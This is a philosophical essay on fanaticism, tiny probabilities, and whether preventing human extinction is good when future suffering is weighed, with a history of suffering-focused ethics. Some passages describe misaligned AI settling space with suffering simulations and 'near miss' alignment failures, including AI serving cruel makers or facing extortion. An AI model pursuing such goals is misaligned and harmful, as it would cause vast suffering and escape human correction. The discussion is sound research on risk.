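Some people will object to multiplying stakes by probabilities, whichever risk it favours. Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that any sure benefit, however great, is worse than a tiny chance of something sufficiently greater. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) illustrates this view with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and the donation has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Maximising expected value favours the research, and would still favour it if the malaria charity could save a billion people.

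Wilkinson accepts that this sounds absurd but argues that the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts the intuition, because people reason badly about small probabilities. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) shows why the absurdity is hard to escape. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, he has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years, and he dies that night.

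Any theory of such choices must be one of three kinds. A reckless theory endorses every swap in the series. A timid theory rejects some swap, however much larger the prize. The third kind allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

All this applies to bad outcomes too. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. A person who is reckless in this sense would accept a guaranteed year of torture to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of sufficiently long torture.

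The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on value, so that beyond some point a larger prize is hardly better. Beckstead and Thomas doubt such limits in general, but especially a limit on badness, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues leaned the same way. They cared less about additional happy people as the numbers rose, but minded additional unhappy people more. Someone who limits goodness but not badness would reject the future-value argument at its largest scales and still find the suffering-risk argument compelling.

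A limit on how bad the total can get also has strange consequences. How much a trillion miserable minds matter would then depend on how much suffering there has already been in galaxies nobody will ever reach. Wilkinson raises the same objection to limits on goodness, under which a choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

Some philosophers would rather give up formal decision theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, treats the theory as a tool that people managed without for most of history and may set aside when it leads to bad results. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks the intuitions against fanaticism conflict with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse. He suggests a compromise that lets people's preferences be incomplete,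 so that in some of these cases they need not rank the sure thing and the gamble. On that approach, a person could work on suffering risk or extinction risk without being obliged to.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler response is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter, and philosophers including Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it.

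Ignoring very small probabilities gives a principled reason to worry about extinction but not about suffering risks. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance and, following Christiano's guess, a suffering catastrophe is 100 times less likely, which puts its chance at 0.05%. Someone who ignores chances below 0.1% will keep the first worry and drop the second, however bad the suffering would be. They can still accept that digital minds matter and that future people count. Their rule is not ad hoc, because it applies equally to positronium and to the devil's tickets.

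The rule needs repair because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, one can describe any outcome so finely that each version of it falls below the threshold. If a hundred different disasters could each cause extinction with a probability of 0.05%, someone following the simple rule would ignore all of them. A better version, which they call tail discounting, uses the probability that things will turn out *at least this badly*. In the example, the chance of something at least as bad as extinction is 5.05%, so extinction counts. The chance of something at least as bad as the suffering catastrophe is 0.05%, so that catastrophe matters only for breaking ties.

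The repaired rule also ignores very good outcomes when the chance of things turning out at least that well is below the threshold. If the chance of a civilisation with Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives is under 0.1%, the rule ignores that possibility, which removes most of the stakes in the future-value argument. Someone can use the threshold to dismiss suffering risks but not extinction risks only if she thinks extinction matters for the sake of people alive now, or of a future that is reasonably likely. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) makes the related point that a focus on extinction is most sensible for someone who thinks astronomically good and astronomically bad futures are both close to impossible.

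The rule could apply to the probability of the outcome or to the probability that one person's action changes it. Extinction may have a 5% chance, but the chance that one donor's money prevents it is nearer to the millionth of a percentage point in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. If the threshold applies to the difference a person makes, it excludes work on both risks. In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) treats the two probabilities separately when she considers the far future. She also discusses conflicts between what each person should do and what everyone should do together. A million people who could each lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point could together lower it by one point, yet under this rule each would have reason to ignore her own contribution.

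Everyday precautions also rely on small probabilities. Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that rejects mainstream longtermist projects without also rejecting reasons to fasten a seatbelt, vote or build safer nuclear reactors. The chance that a seatbelt saves someone's life on a particular trip is well below 0.1%. The wearer could reply that she should add up all the trips she'll ever take, but someone who worries about suffering risk could likewise add up all the ways that extreme suffering could come about.

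A threshold also makes very small differences decisive. Someone who puts the probability of the suffering catastrophe at 0.09% does nothing about it, but if she raises her estimate to 0.11%, she may have to put it above everything else. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 lives, but with a 1% risk of a fault that leaves only 999 saved, is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the prize by ten and taking one life off the faulty case, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an immense number of people and saves nobody in the faulty case. A timid theory will at some point have to call a raffle like this no better than the original, even though every step looked like an improvement.

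Kosonen finds that people who ignore small probabilities can be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of choices that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss. She considers one of these money pumps a difficult challenge for the view that we should ignore small probabilities.

These drawbacks are serious, but every other way out of the devil's series has drawbacks too. The threshold is therefore a reasonable basis for stopping at extinction rather than going on to suffering, if a person's estimates for the two fall on either side of it. It would not help Ana, because her invented estimates of 5% for extinction and 2.75% for suffering fall on the same side.

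### Pascal's wager

Suffering risks often remind new readers of Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the stakes are infinite. Daniel said in his 2017 talk that if his audience remembered one thing about the probability of suffering risks, it should be that "This is not Pascal's wager!"

Daniel's reason was that Pascal's argument depends on one arbitrarily chosen ancient collection of books, whereas worries about suffering risk draw on scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works. Nothing shows that the hell those books describe is more probable than one with different entry rules, and the possibility of a god who punishes believers would cancel Pascal's argument out. For suffering risk, we can use the scientific theories and general knowledge to estimate how likely various futures are. Such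 an estimate would be very uncertain, but Daniel thought it could in principle show that the risk is not negligible.

Daniel is right that the two arguments have different sources. Factory farms exist, wars happen without anyone wanting the suffering they cause, and most of the survey participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected digital minds. But an estimate based on such evidence can still be as low as one in a billion, and someone who worked on suffering risk at those odds because the stakes were so large would be reasoning as Pascal did. Daniel's reply holds for people whose estimates are above a fraction of a percent. That includes Christiano, who guesses that the risk is a hundredth of the risk of extinction, provided he thinks extinction reasonably likely.

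The arbitrariness can also return when someone has to choose what to do. Pascal couldn't tell whether belief would bring him closer to heaven or to some other god's hell. Similarly, a person who wants to reduce suffering risk needs evidence that her project makes it less likely, and for speculative projects the evidence may barely favour that over making it more likely. Her decision would then depend on tiny, poorly supported differences in probability multiplied by enormous stakes, even if the risk itself were 5%. The same problem arises for attempts to prevent extinction.

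### Arguments that need neither

The present-people argument needs no such multiplication. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 400 million lives, and a policy that lowered the chance by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million. Those lives matter even if we don't count future people. The philosopher David Thorstad, the guest on Pierson and Gibert's podcast, says the movement's recent focus on AI has come with arguments that people needn't be longtermists to worry about the risks.

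Thorstad doesn't think existential risk is very high, and that doubt matters more for an argument without vast stakes. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, a health charity might well do more good than work to prevent extinction. The future-value argument could still hold at those odds because trillions of future lives would be at stake, but the present-people argument has force only if extinction is reasonably likely.

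The argument from suffering also has a modest version. Ana put the chance that people would create and neglect vast numbers of suffering digital minds at 2.25%. If there were a trillion of them, the expected number of miserable lives would be 22.5 billion. This estimate doesn't require people to settle space, and no sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude a 2.25% chance. It does assume that a distressed program matters about as much as a distressed human. If each program mattered a thousandth as much, the total would be equivalent to 22.5 million miserable human lives, well below the 400 million expected deaths from extinction.

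## When preventing extinction could raise the risk of suffering

Human survival makes bad futures possible as well as good ones, so whether preventing extinction does good overall depends on what a person expects the future to hold and how much weight they give to suffering. People who work to prevent extinction and become concerned about suffering risks may therefore have reason to change their work. If that concern simply extended the case against extinction, they should mostly continue what they were already doing.

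### When survival is worth having

Althaus and Gloor, in their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny share of the tickets lead to what almost anyone would call a utopia. Many others combine vast happiness with serious suffering, and the worst bring suffering on a scale nobody has ever seen. Someone who lowers the risk of extinction buys more tickets but can't choose which ones.

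Let *H* be the amount of happiness a person expects if humanity survives, *S* the amount of suffering, and *r* her exchange rate, in units of happiness per unit of suffering. Suppose also that extinction leaves an empty universe, which scores zero. Then

value of survival = *H* − *r* × *S*

An act that raises the probability of survival by *p* adds *p* × (*H* − *r* × *S*) to the expected value of the future. Since *p* is positive, the act does good only if

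*H* ÷ *S* > *r*

So the tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the exchange rate.

The vast mixed future described earlier contains 90 trillion happy lives and 10 trillion miserable ones. At an exchange rate of one, it is worth 80 trillion happy lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 80 million. At an exchange rate of 100, it is worth minus 910 trillion, so the same reduction in risk is a loss of 910 million. The welfare of people alive today is too small to change either result.

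One reason to use a rate of 100 is Gloor's guess, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, that a view will clearly put suffering first if it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the greatest happiness. At a rate of 100, more than 99% of equally intense lives would have to be happy for survival to be worth having, and at 1,000, more than 99.9% would. For someone who holds the procreation asymmetry, almost nothing counts towards *H*, which is why extinction ranked above the vast mixed future on that view.

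The effective altruists who expected a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering could require 1,000 units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering and still favour survival. Althaus and Gloor reply that nobody knows enough about the future to justify such a ratio. Even a small doubt lowers it sharply. Suppose a person is 99% sure of the million-to-one forecast but gives a 1% chance to a future of the same size that is half happiness and half suffering. On average, the future then contains only about 200 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, because nearly all the expected suffering comes from the unlikely case. That ratio favours survival if 100 units of happiness outweigh one of suffering, but not if it takes 1,000.

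Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they think most of the expected happiness lies in a few unlikely futures, so the typical future is worse than the average suggests.

### Tomasik's nuclear winter

The calculation so far assumes that an act changes only whether humanity has a future, but most real projects also change what that future is like. In 2013, Tomasik tried to count both effects for work on preventing nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war.

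He thought settling space was about 70% likely to be bad overall and 30% likely to be good. Scoring a bad outcome as −1 and a good one as +1 gives an expected value of −0.4. He put the chance that a nuclear winter would permanently halt technology at 0.004. He supposed that nuclear destruction was 40 times as likely to do great harm but let people recover, a probability of 0.16. He also supposed that humanity has a 20% chance of settling space, and that a future without nuclear destruction would be 5% less barbaric.

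Preventing nuclear winter then does harm by letting a civilisation that would have stalled go on to settle space (0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016). It also does good, because a civilisation that would have recovered in a harsher form avoids the destruction (0.16 × 5% × 0.2 = 0.0016). The two effects cancel out, and Tomasik acknowledged that he had rigged the numbers to produce this result, though he found them plausible.

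The 5% figure was meant to include rare but extreme cases. A 5% chance that nuclear war would make the future twice as bad would give this figure, as would a 0.5% chance of making it eleven times as bad. If the true figure were 10%, the benefit would be twice the harm.

The sum also uses inconsistent chances of space settlement. It estimates the harm as if every prevented standstill would lead to settlement, but the benefit as if settlement had only a 20% chance. Using 20% for both reduces the harm to 0.00032, and preventing nuclear winter then does more good than harm on his other figures.

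All these figures were one person's guesses in 2013, and he soon became less confident in the argument. On 19 March that year he added a note saying that further reading had made him more worried that people who work to prevent extinction might, on balance, be causing astronomical suffering.

The calculation still helps show which projects a person worried about suffering should welcome. The answer depends on how many catastrophes humanity would survive for each one it would not. Tomasik was less troubled by work to prevent war, pandemics and bad government, which mostly threaten to leave a damaged civilisation behind. He worried more about work to reduce the risks of nanotechnology, because he thought its dangers came closer to pure extinction. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would be the extreme case, since it would leave no survivors whose values could get worse.

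### Would civilisation recover?

Gloor asked a similar question about engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If a catastrophe only delays space settlement, preventing the catastrophe does little to change the number of future beings, because even a delay of thousands of years is short compared with the life of a galaxy. He therefore needed to know how often a catastrophe would prevent settlement permanently rather than delay it.

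In a 2018 essay, last updated in July 2021, Gloor put the chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement at roughly 80 to 93%. He had talked to researchers who had studied the question but said he had not thought about it in much detail. He concluded that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make space settlement 10 to 20% more likely. That figure applies only if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of one were 10%, preventing it would raise the chance of settlement by two percentage points at most.

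He then guessed that a rebuilt civilisation would probably treat its weakest members worse than ours will, because of damaged international relations or harsher values. But he also thought a slower recovery, perhaps for lack of fossil fuels, could spread power more evenly and change the odds of an arms race. He tentatively judged that, for people who put suffering first, the benefits of a more stable world did not fully offset the greater chance of space settlement. He stressed that new insights might change his mind.

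Someone who accepts the future-value argument will want both a treaty that makes nuclear war less likely and a network of shelters that would let a few thousand people survive one. Someone with a high exchange rate can support the treaty for the sake of a calmer world, but the shelters do nothing to prevent the war, and they make it more likely that traumatised survivors will eventually settle space. Althaus and Gloor use shelters as an example of a project that might save humanity but make its future worse.

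Gloor considers work on emergency foods that people could produce after a catastrophe ruined ordinary farming. If these foods only helped survivors recover faster, the survivors might rebuild from a less desperate position, which could be safer from his point of view too.

### Why AI is different

Scoring extinction as zero makes sense for a virus that kills everyone and leaves no civilization behind, but not for AI. A nuclear war would set technology back, whereas a misaligned AI that killed everyone might go on to settle space itself, and its workers and simulations could suffer. Preventing this kind of extinction can therefore also prevent a suffering risk.

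This gives people concerned about either extinction or suffering a reason to work on alignment. An AI whose goals included concern for suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid causing it. Gloor suggests that it might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or use slightly less productive robots that are happy most of the time.

The difficulty is that alignment work can also change how AI goes wrong. An AI with goals unrelated to human values has no particular interest in minds. One that engineers have brought close to human values does, and a mistake at that point might be worse than indifference. This is the near miss, and Gloor describes several ways it could happen:

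- The AI does exactly what its makers want, and they want something terrible. They might hate some group of people, or hand everyone, including sadists, an enormous share of the universe to use as they please.
- The makers fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out some kinds of mind. People value sentient life, so an AI that shared their values might fill simulated landscapes or games with creatures whose suffering it had no instruction to notice.
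- The makers ask for as many happy minds as possible, and a misunderstanding gives them as many minds as possible in conditions that don't reliably produce happiness.
- The AI cares about people and has to compete with an AI that does not, which exposes it to the kind of extortion described earlier.

Gloor thinks most botched attempts at alignment, or near misses, would involve about as much suffering as an AI with arbitrary goals, but he worries about the few that would be much worse. Even a few could outweigh the benefit of more frequent success. Suppose an AI with unrelated goals causes 10 units of suffering, and a successfully aligned one causes none. Without alignment work, the chance of success is 20%, so expected suffering is 80% × 10, or 8 units. With it, the chance of success rises to 40%, the chance of unrelated goals falls to 40%, and the remaining 20% are near misses. If nine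 in ten near misses cause 10 units and one in ten causes 200, the average near miss causes 29. Expected suffering is then 4 + 5.8, or 9.8 units, so the work makes the expected outcome worse even though it doubles the chance of success. If the worst near misses caused only 50 units, the total would be 6.8, and the work would reduce expected suffering.

Under the future-value argument, doubling the chance of success would settle the matter in either case. A person focused on suffering also has to ask what kind of alignment work it is. Gloor favours corrigible AI, which people can still correct or switch off, because this gives them more time to notice a flaw. He also suggests starting with AI that has limited effects and could help prevent an arms race. Like Yudkowsky, he would keep a full description of human values out of early systems.

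Overall, he judged that from the standpoint of people who put suffering first, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good if nobody pays attention to the worst failures, and strongly good if researchers do. He expected both camps to agree on most of the best approaches if researchers did not feel they were running out of time. A team in a hurry may have to choose between making success more likely and making the worst failures less likely.

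### The case that survival is good on most views

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion about reducing extinction risk in general. They began with the total view and asked what would happen if humanity spread through space much as it is today, taking its farms and wildlife along.

The model gave a positive result when it weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and a negative one when it used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person counts for a ten-thousandth of a person by neuron count and a hundredth by the square root. Using the square root therefore gives small wild animals, many of which die in pain soon after birth, far more influence on the total.

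They put more trust in a general argument about what future people and their successors will want. Such agents will probably care about some things we find good and some we find neutral, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we find bad. If they can get what they want, good should outweigh bad on average.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also question giving extinction a score of zero. If humans disappeared, another species, aliens or a runaway AI might settle space instead, and might do it more cruelly. There might also be suffering elsewhere in the universe that our descendants could relieve. And many efforts to prevent extinction make the world more peaceful and cooperative, or prevent lesser catastrophes. Overall, they consider such efforts somewhere between neutral and extremely good on most views that judge acts by their consequences. They accept that a strong focus on suffering makes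 survival look unattractive at first, but think these points considerably strengthen the case for preventing extinction.

Like DiGiovanni, they give little weight to the argument that survivors could keep thinking about ethics and act on what they learn, because compassionate people would not control the worst futures. Gloor agrees but still gives the argument some weight, because even careful people may have risks left to reduce and may learn something that changes how we should see the whole question.

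In his reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni calculates that if settlement of space by humans would be bad, and there is a 25% chance that someone else would settle it if we died out, preventing our extinction reduces suffering only if their settlement would be more than four times as bad as ours. He argues that even this calculation is too favorable to preventing extinction, because a new species would need millions of years to develop and could then reach less of the universe.

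He also doubts that our descendants would relieve more suffering elsewhere than they caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had assumed that our descendants would spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse on reflection as on opposite goals. DiGiovanni would allow at most ten times as much, which is enough to reverse that part of their conclusion. He also points out that a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or simulating them, adds one Earth's worth of expected wildlife. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can set this last argument aside.

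Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote another reply as an exercise in criticism, having agreed in advance to argue against the claim. One member of the team nevertheless ended up hopeful. He thought the future's expected value came almost entirely from extreme outcomes, and found it much easier to imagine a powerful AI seeking what is good than one seeking what is bad. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, lists six arguments on each side of the debate about human expansion, and several are opposites, such as historical progress and historical harms. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon, since every argument extrapolates from a single civilisation that has barely left its planet.

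### Risk aversion without extra weight on suffering

In the arguments so far, anyone who opposed human survival either expected the future to be bad or gave suffering extra weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a person who does neither. She considers a unit of suffering exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good, and she thinks a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

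In his example, there is a one in 100,000 chance of a long happy future worth 10¹⁹ years of excellent life, and a one in ten million chance of a long miserable future worth minus 10¹⁹ years. There is a 1% chance of extinction within a century, and otherwise humanity has a modest future worth 10¹¹ years. A charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, without changing the relative chances of the other futures, adds about a billion years of excellent life in expectation, so it does very well by the standard of ordinary expected value.

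But many people are averse to risk. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher choosing between two nature reserves. At one she will certainly see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has a higher expected value, but choosing the certain 49 doesn't seem irrational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows for this. It weights each outcome partly by its rank from worst to best. The weight is R(the chance of doing at least this well) − R(the chance of doing better), where R is a function describing a person's attitude to risk. If R(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses functions such as R(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, which shrinks the weight of unlikely good outcomes. A birdwatcher with this attitude would take a guaranteed 36 species over the gamble.

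Applied to humanity, the function lowers the weight of the long happy future from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, and raises the weight of the long miserable future from one in ten million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future then counts nearly five times as heavily as the happy one, so the charity does harm by this standard. A fund that made a painless end to humanity slightly more likely would rank above doing nothing.

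Pettigrew further suggests that this might hold for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. If the leader of a group of roped climbers can't consult the others, and some of them would refuse a dangerous stretch, it seems she should turn back. People choosing on behalf of future generations might likewise have to give extra weight to the cautious. But he doesn't recommend acting on this conclusion. He is agnostic about what it shows, and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the longtermist's values or the focus on consequences.

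The result also reverses if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its happiness alone. Giving to the charity is then the better choice again for someone with this attitude to risk. It can also be the better choice if the charity spends part of its money on making any future better.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object to adopting the risk attitudes of future people, because our choices help determine who those people are. They imagine a woman who could have a child now or later. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

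They also point out that even a very cautious person has better options than extinction. Given the same reduction in the chance of a long miserable future, replacing that future with a good one is better than replacing it with extinction. So she should work directly against permanent tyranny, war and factory farming.

Finally, they separate fear of risk from concern about suffering with a case about two planets. Each planet's civilisation has a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia and will otherwise become a utopia, and both will have the same outcome. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia there, so someone who wants to prevent suffering should wait. Buchak's theory, with a moderately cautious function, recommends that humanity end itself now, because waiting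 also lowers the chance of a utopia on the other planet, and that loss counts for more than the gain. Pettigrew's risk-averse person and a person with suffering-focused values may both mistrust humanity's survival, but they would choose differently in this case.

### Improving the future instead

Even if survival is good, improving the future may do more good than making survival more likely. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in 2025, William MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good things are if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving humanity would achieve only 10% of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it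 to 80%. The second gain is 36 times as large, though it may be much harder to achieve.

This reasoning belongs to the future-value argument. It doesn't give suffering extra weight, and the bad futures it covers include merely mediocre ones. In a related point, Gloor guessed that a near-perfect settled universe was about 40 times less likely than one with far less happiness. He thought improving the future was probably at least as important as making sure it happens, even for people who mainly want a vast happy civilisation.

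In March 2025, the EA Forum held an "Existential Choices" debate week on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which humanity survives. A person could favour the second option because she fears that digital minds will be treated cruelly, or because she expects a comfortable future that wastes most of its potential. These reasons lead to different projects. If humanity prevented cruelty to digital minds, it would address the first concern but could still waste the potential of other galaxies.

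### Why nobody should try to raise the risk of extinction

Tomasik, Gloor and DiGiovanni all reject any attempt to hasten human extinction, for reasons that don't depend on expecting the future to go well. Those reasons can therefore apply even to people who think survival does more harm than good.

One is cooperation, which is prudent as well as required by Gloor's duty to respect other people's life goals. If one donor spends a million dollars on preventing extinction and another spends a million on hindering her, they may well achieve nothing. If both instead fund work on AI that people can correct, each gets something she values. Tomasik wanted those who feared space settlement to remain friends with those who hoped for it, since friends are more likely to listen to requests such as not spreading wildlife or not running simulations full of suffering. He also noted that the Unabomber's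 violence had damaged the reputation of other critics of technology.

Another reason is moral uncertainty. One way to handle it is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view holds seats in proportion to one's confidence in it. Even a party with a fifth of the seats would fight hard against extinction if it saw that as the greatest possible loss, and would concede other issues in return. Althaus and Gloor use the same idea to argue that reducing suffering deserves many votes, and they add that even people focused on suffering should welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

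The attempt would also probably cause the suffering it was meant to prevent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the realistic routes to an early extinction involve violence, and that war or an attempt to race ahead with dangerous AI would also make a long, miserable future more likely. Gloor's own estimates support the same conclusion. If 80 to 93% of biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement, then most attempts would kill a great many people and leave a poorer, more frightened humanity to settle space later.

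Knutsson (2022), who thinks the best possible population size is zero, also defends only moderate acts in a paper on what is permissible for someone who considers extinction less bad than survival. These acts are mostly choices about priorities and trade-offs, such as how much to spend on colonising space and how much on preventing gruesome suffering. Declining to fund a shelter is a choice of this kind.

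### Whether different advice means different premises

Concern about extinction and concern about suffering risks lead to different conclusions about disaster shelters, some kinds of alignment work and, for some people, whether humanity's survival is good at all. This can make them seem to rest on different premises, since extending an argument shouldn't reverse its conclusions.

Sometimes the practical advice reverses even though no moral premise has changed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* counts the potential lives lost with each second of delay in colonizing space, which seems to call for haste. Yet Bostrom uses the same premise to put safety far ahead of speed.

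Someone's views can fail the survival condition in two ways. One way is to expect too little happiness for each unit of suffering, as someone on the total view would if she came to forecast 60 trillion miserable lives in the vast mixed future. For her, concern about suffering is a further step in the same reasoning, and it reverses her earlier conclusion. The other way is to accept a separate moral premise, either a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering or the view that new happy lives have no weight. Pettigrew's cautious person gets the same advice from an attitude to risk.

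A person could find out which kind of disagreement she is having by asking what would change her mind about the shelters. If a more optimistic forecast would change it, say nine happy lives for each miserable one, she is still reasoning from the total view. If she would oppose the shelters until 99.9% of lives were happy, her opposition comes mostly from her moral weights.

Agreement about what to do can mislead in the same way. Someone who wants a vast, happy future and someone who would be content with an empty universe may both spend their careers making AI easier to correct, for almost entirely different reasons.

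## Where concern about suffering risks came from

The idea that relieving misery matters more than creating happiness is much older than the worry that AI might kill everyone. It became a concern about cosmic suffering between about 2006 and 2016, when people combined it with forecasts such as the settlement of space and AI that escapes control. Those forecasts came largely from people who wanted humanity to survive and spread. Most of this happened on a few small websites where people who hoped for space settlement and people who feared it replied to one another.

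### Popper and the painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945. In a passage that *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reproduces from the 1952 edition, he saw "no symmetry between suffering and happiness, or between pain and pleasure". He thought that someone in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is already doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. He also worried that rulers could use the promise of the greatest happiness to excuse a benevolent dictatorship, so he wanted governments to fight avoidable misery and leave the pursuit of happiness mostly to private initiative. He does not discuss human survival or the distant future in the passage.

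Extinction entered the discussion as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to have as little suffering as possible. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), Ninian Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on this view the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought we would rightly call this wicked. He admitted that the example was fanciful, though less so than it would once have been, and by then the hydrogen bomb existed.

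Smart made the same point about killing one person, since the toothache and illness that lie ahead of most people would outweigh a moment's pain from a dagger in the back. He conceded that Popper had two further principles, against tyranny and intolerance, which the ruler would probably violate. But he thought tyranny was wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer that misery after the weapon was used. He added, with some sarcasm, that the ruler would be the saviour of mankind and of the animals too.

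His brother, J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), thought that we should be charitable and not read Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense. Whatever Popper meant, philosophers were still using the objection in the 2010s. Toby Ord, for example, argued that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means.

Smart's example relies only on the certainty that living people will go on having toothaches, whereas concern about suffering risks depends on predicting misery on a scale nobody has seen. A philosopher in 1958 could therefore hold the view that Smart attacked without any notion of suffering risks, and a person today can fear suffering risks while thinking that life is well worth the toothaches.

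### Tomasik's change of mind

Brian Tomasik, whose nuclear winter estimates appeared earlier, describes how he came to the subject in *History of This Website*, on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering. He began writing philosophy for a school assignment in 2003. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to David Pearce, whose manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pearce encouraged him to start a website and soon reserved an address for it.

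Until then, Tomasik says, he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" along the lines of Peter Singer, and he regarded creating new happy beings as a moral priority, which is the fourth premise of the future-value argument. He gave up that view during 2006. Pearce's writing made him think harder about how awful suffering is, and he met a friend who felt that no happiness could outweigh the most extreme suffering. In 2008 he changed the site's title from *A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism* to *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, partly because he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism and partly because almost everyone supports reducing suffering.

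This is one man's recollection, written years later. The outline fits the independent dates in Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, which lists the web address as registered on 12 June 2006. He is the only source for the reasons for the change.

His concern soon extended to animals. The EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* credits him with doing perhaps more than anyone else to establish the study of wild animal welfare. This matters for what followed because someone who sees a forest as a place of mass suffering would worry about humanity planting forests on other planets.

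### What Bostrom's side had noticed

Pearce is also linked to the history of existential risk through Nick Bostrom, with whom he founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The association promoted using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and disease. Pearce looked forward to the end of suffering, while Bostrom increasingly wrote about what might stop humanity from reaching a wonderful future.

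Bostrom did count suffering in 2002, when he wrote that even the worst disasters so far, including both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. He also allowed, as described earlier, that extinction would be no disaster if being alive were worse than not existing. But he set this possibility aside, and a year later *Astronomical Waste* treated the future as something precious that humanity could lose.

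Bostrom's gloomiest early scenario did not involve much suffering. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined that beings who enjoy fun, leisure and friendship might lose out to others who work harder and waste nothing. Competition would then gradually remove most of what makes life worth having. He thought only a "singleton", a single power able to set the rules for everyone, could prevent this.

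### Felicifia

The two groups met on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians. According to the *Complete archive of the Felicifia forum*, Seth Baum started it as a personal blog in September 2006 and opened it to others that December. He took the name from Jeremy Bentham's felicific calculus, a method for adding up pleasures and pains. Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper built a second version in 2008, according to EA Forum's *Felicifia*.

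The membership shows how close the two concerns were in practice. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis remembers Tomasik, Ord, William MacAskill, Carl Shulman and Robert Wiblin among those active there. Ord and MacAskill became two of the best-known advocates of protecting humanity's future, and Wiblin later interviewed Cotra about the train to crazy town.

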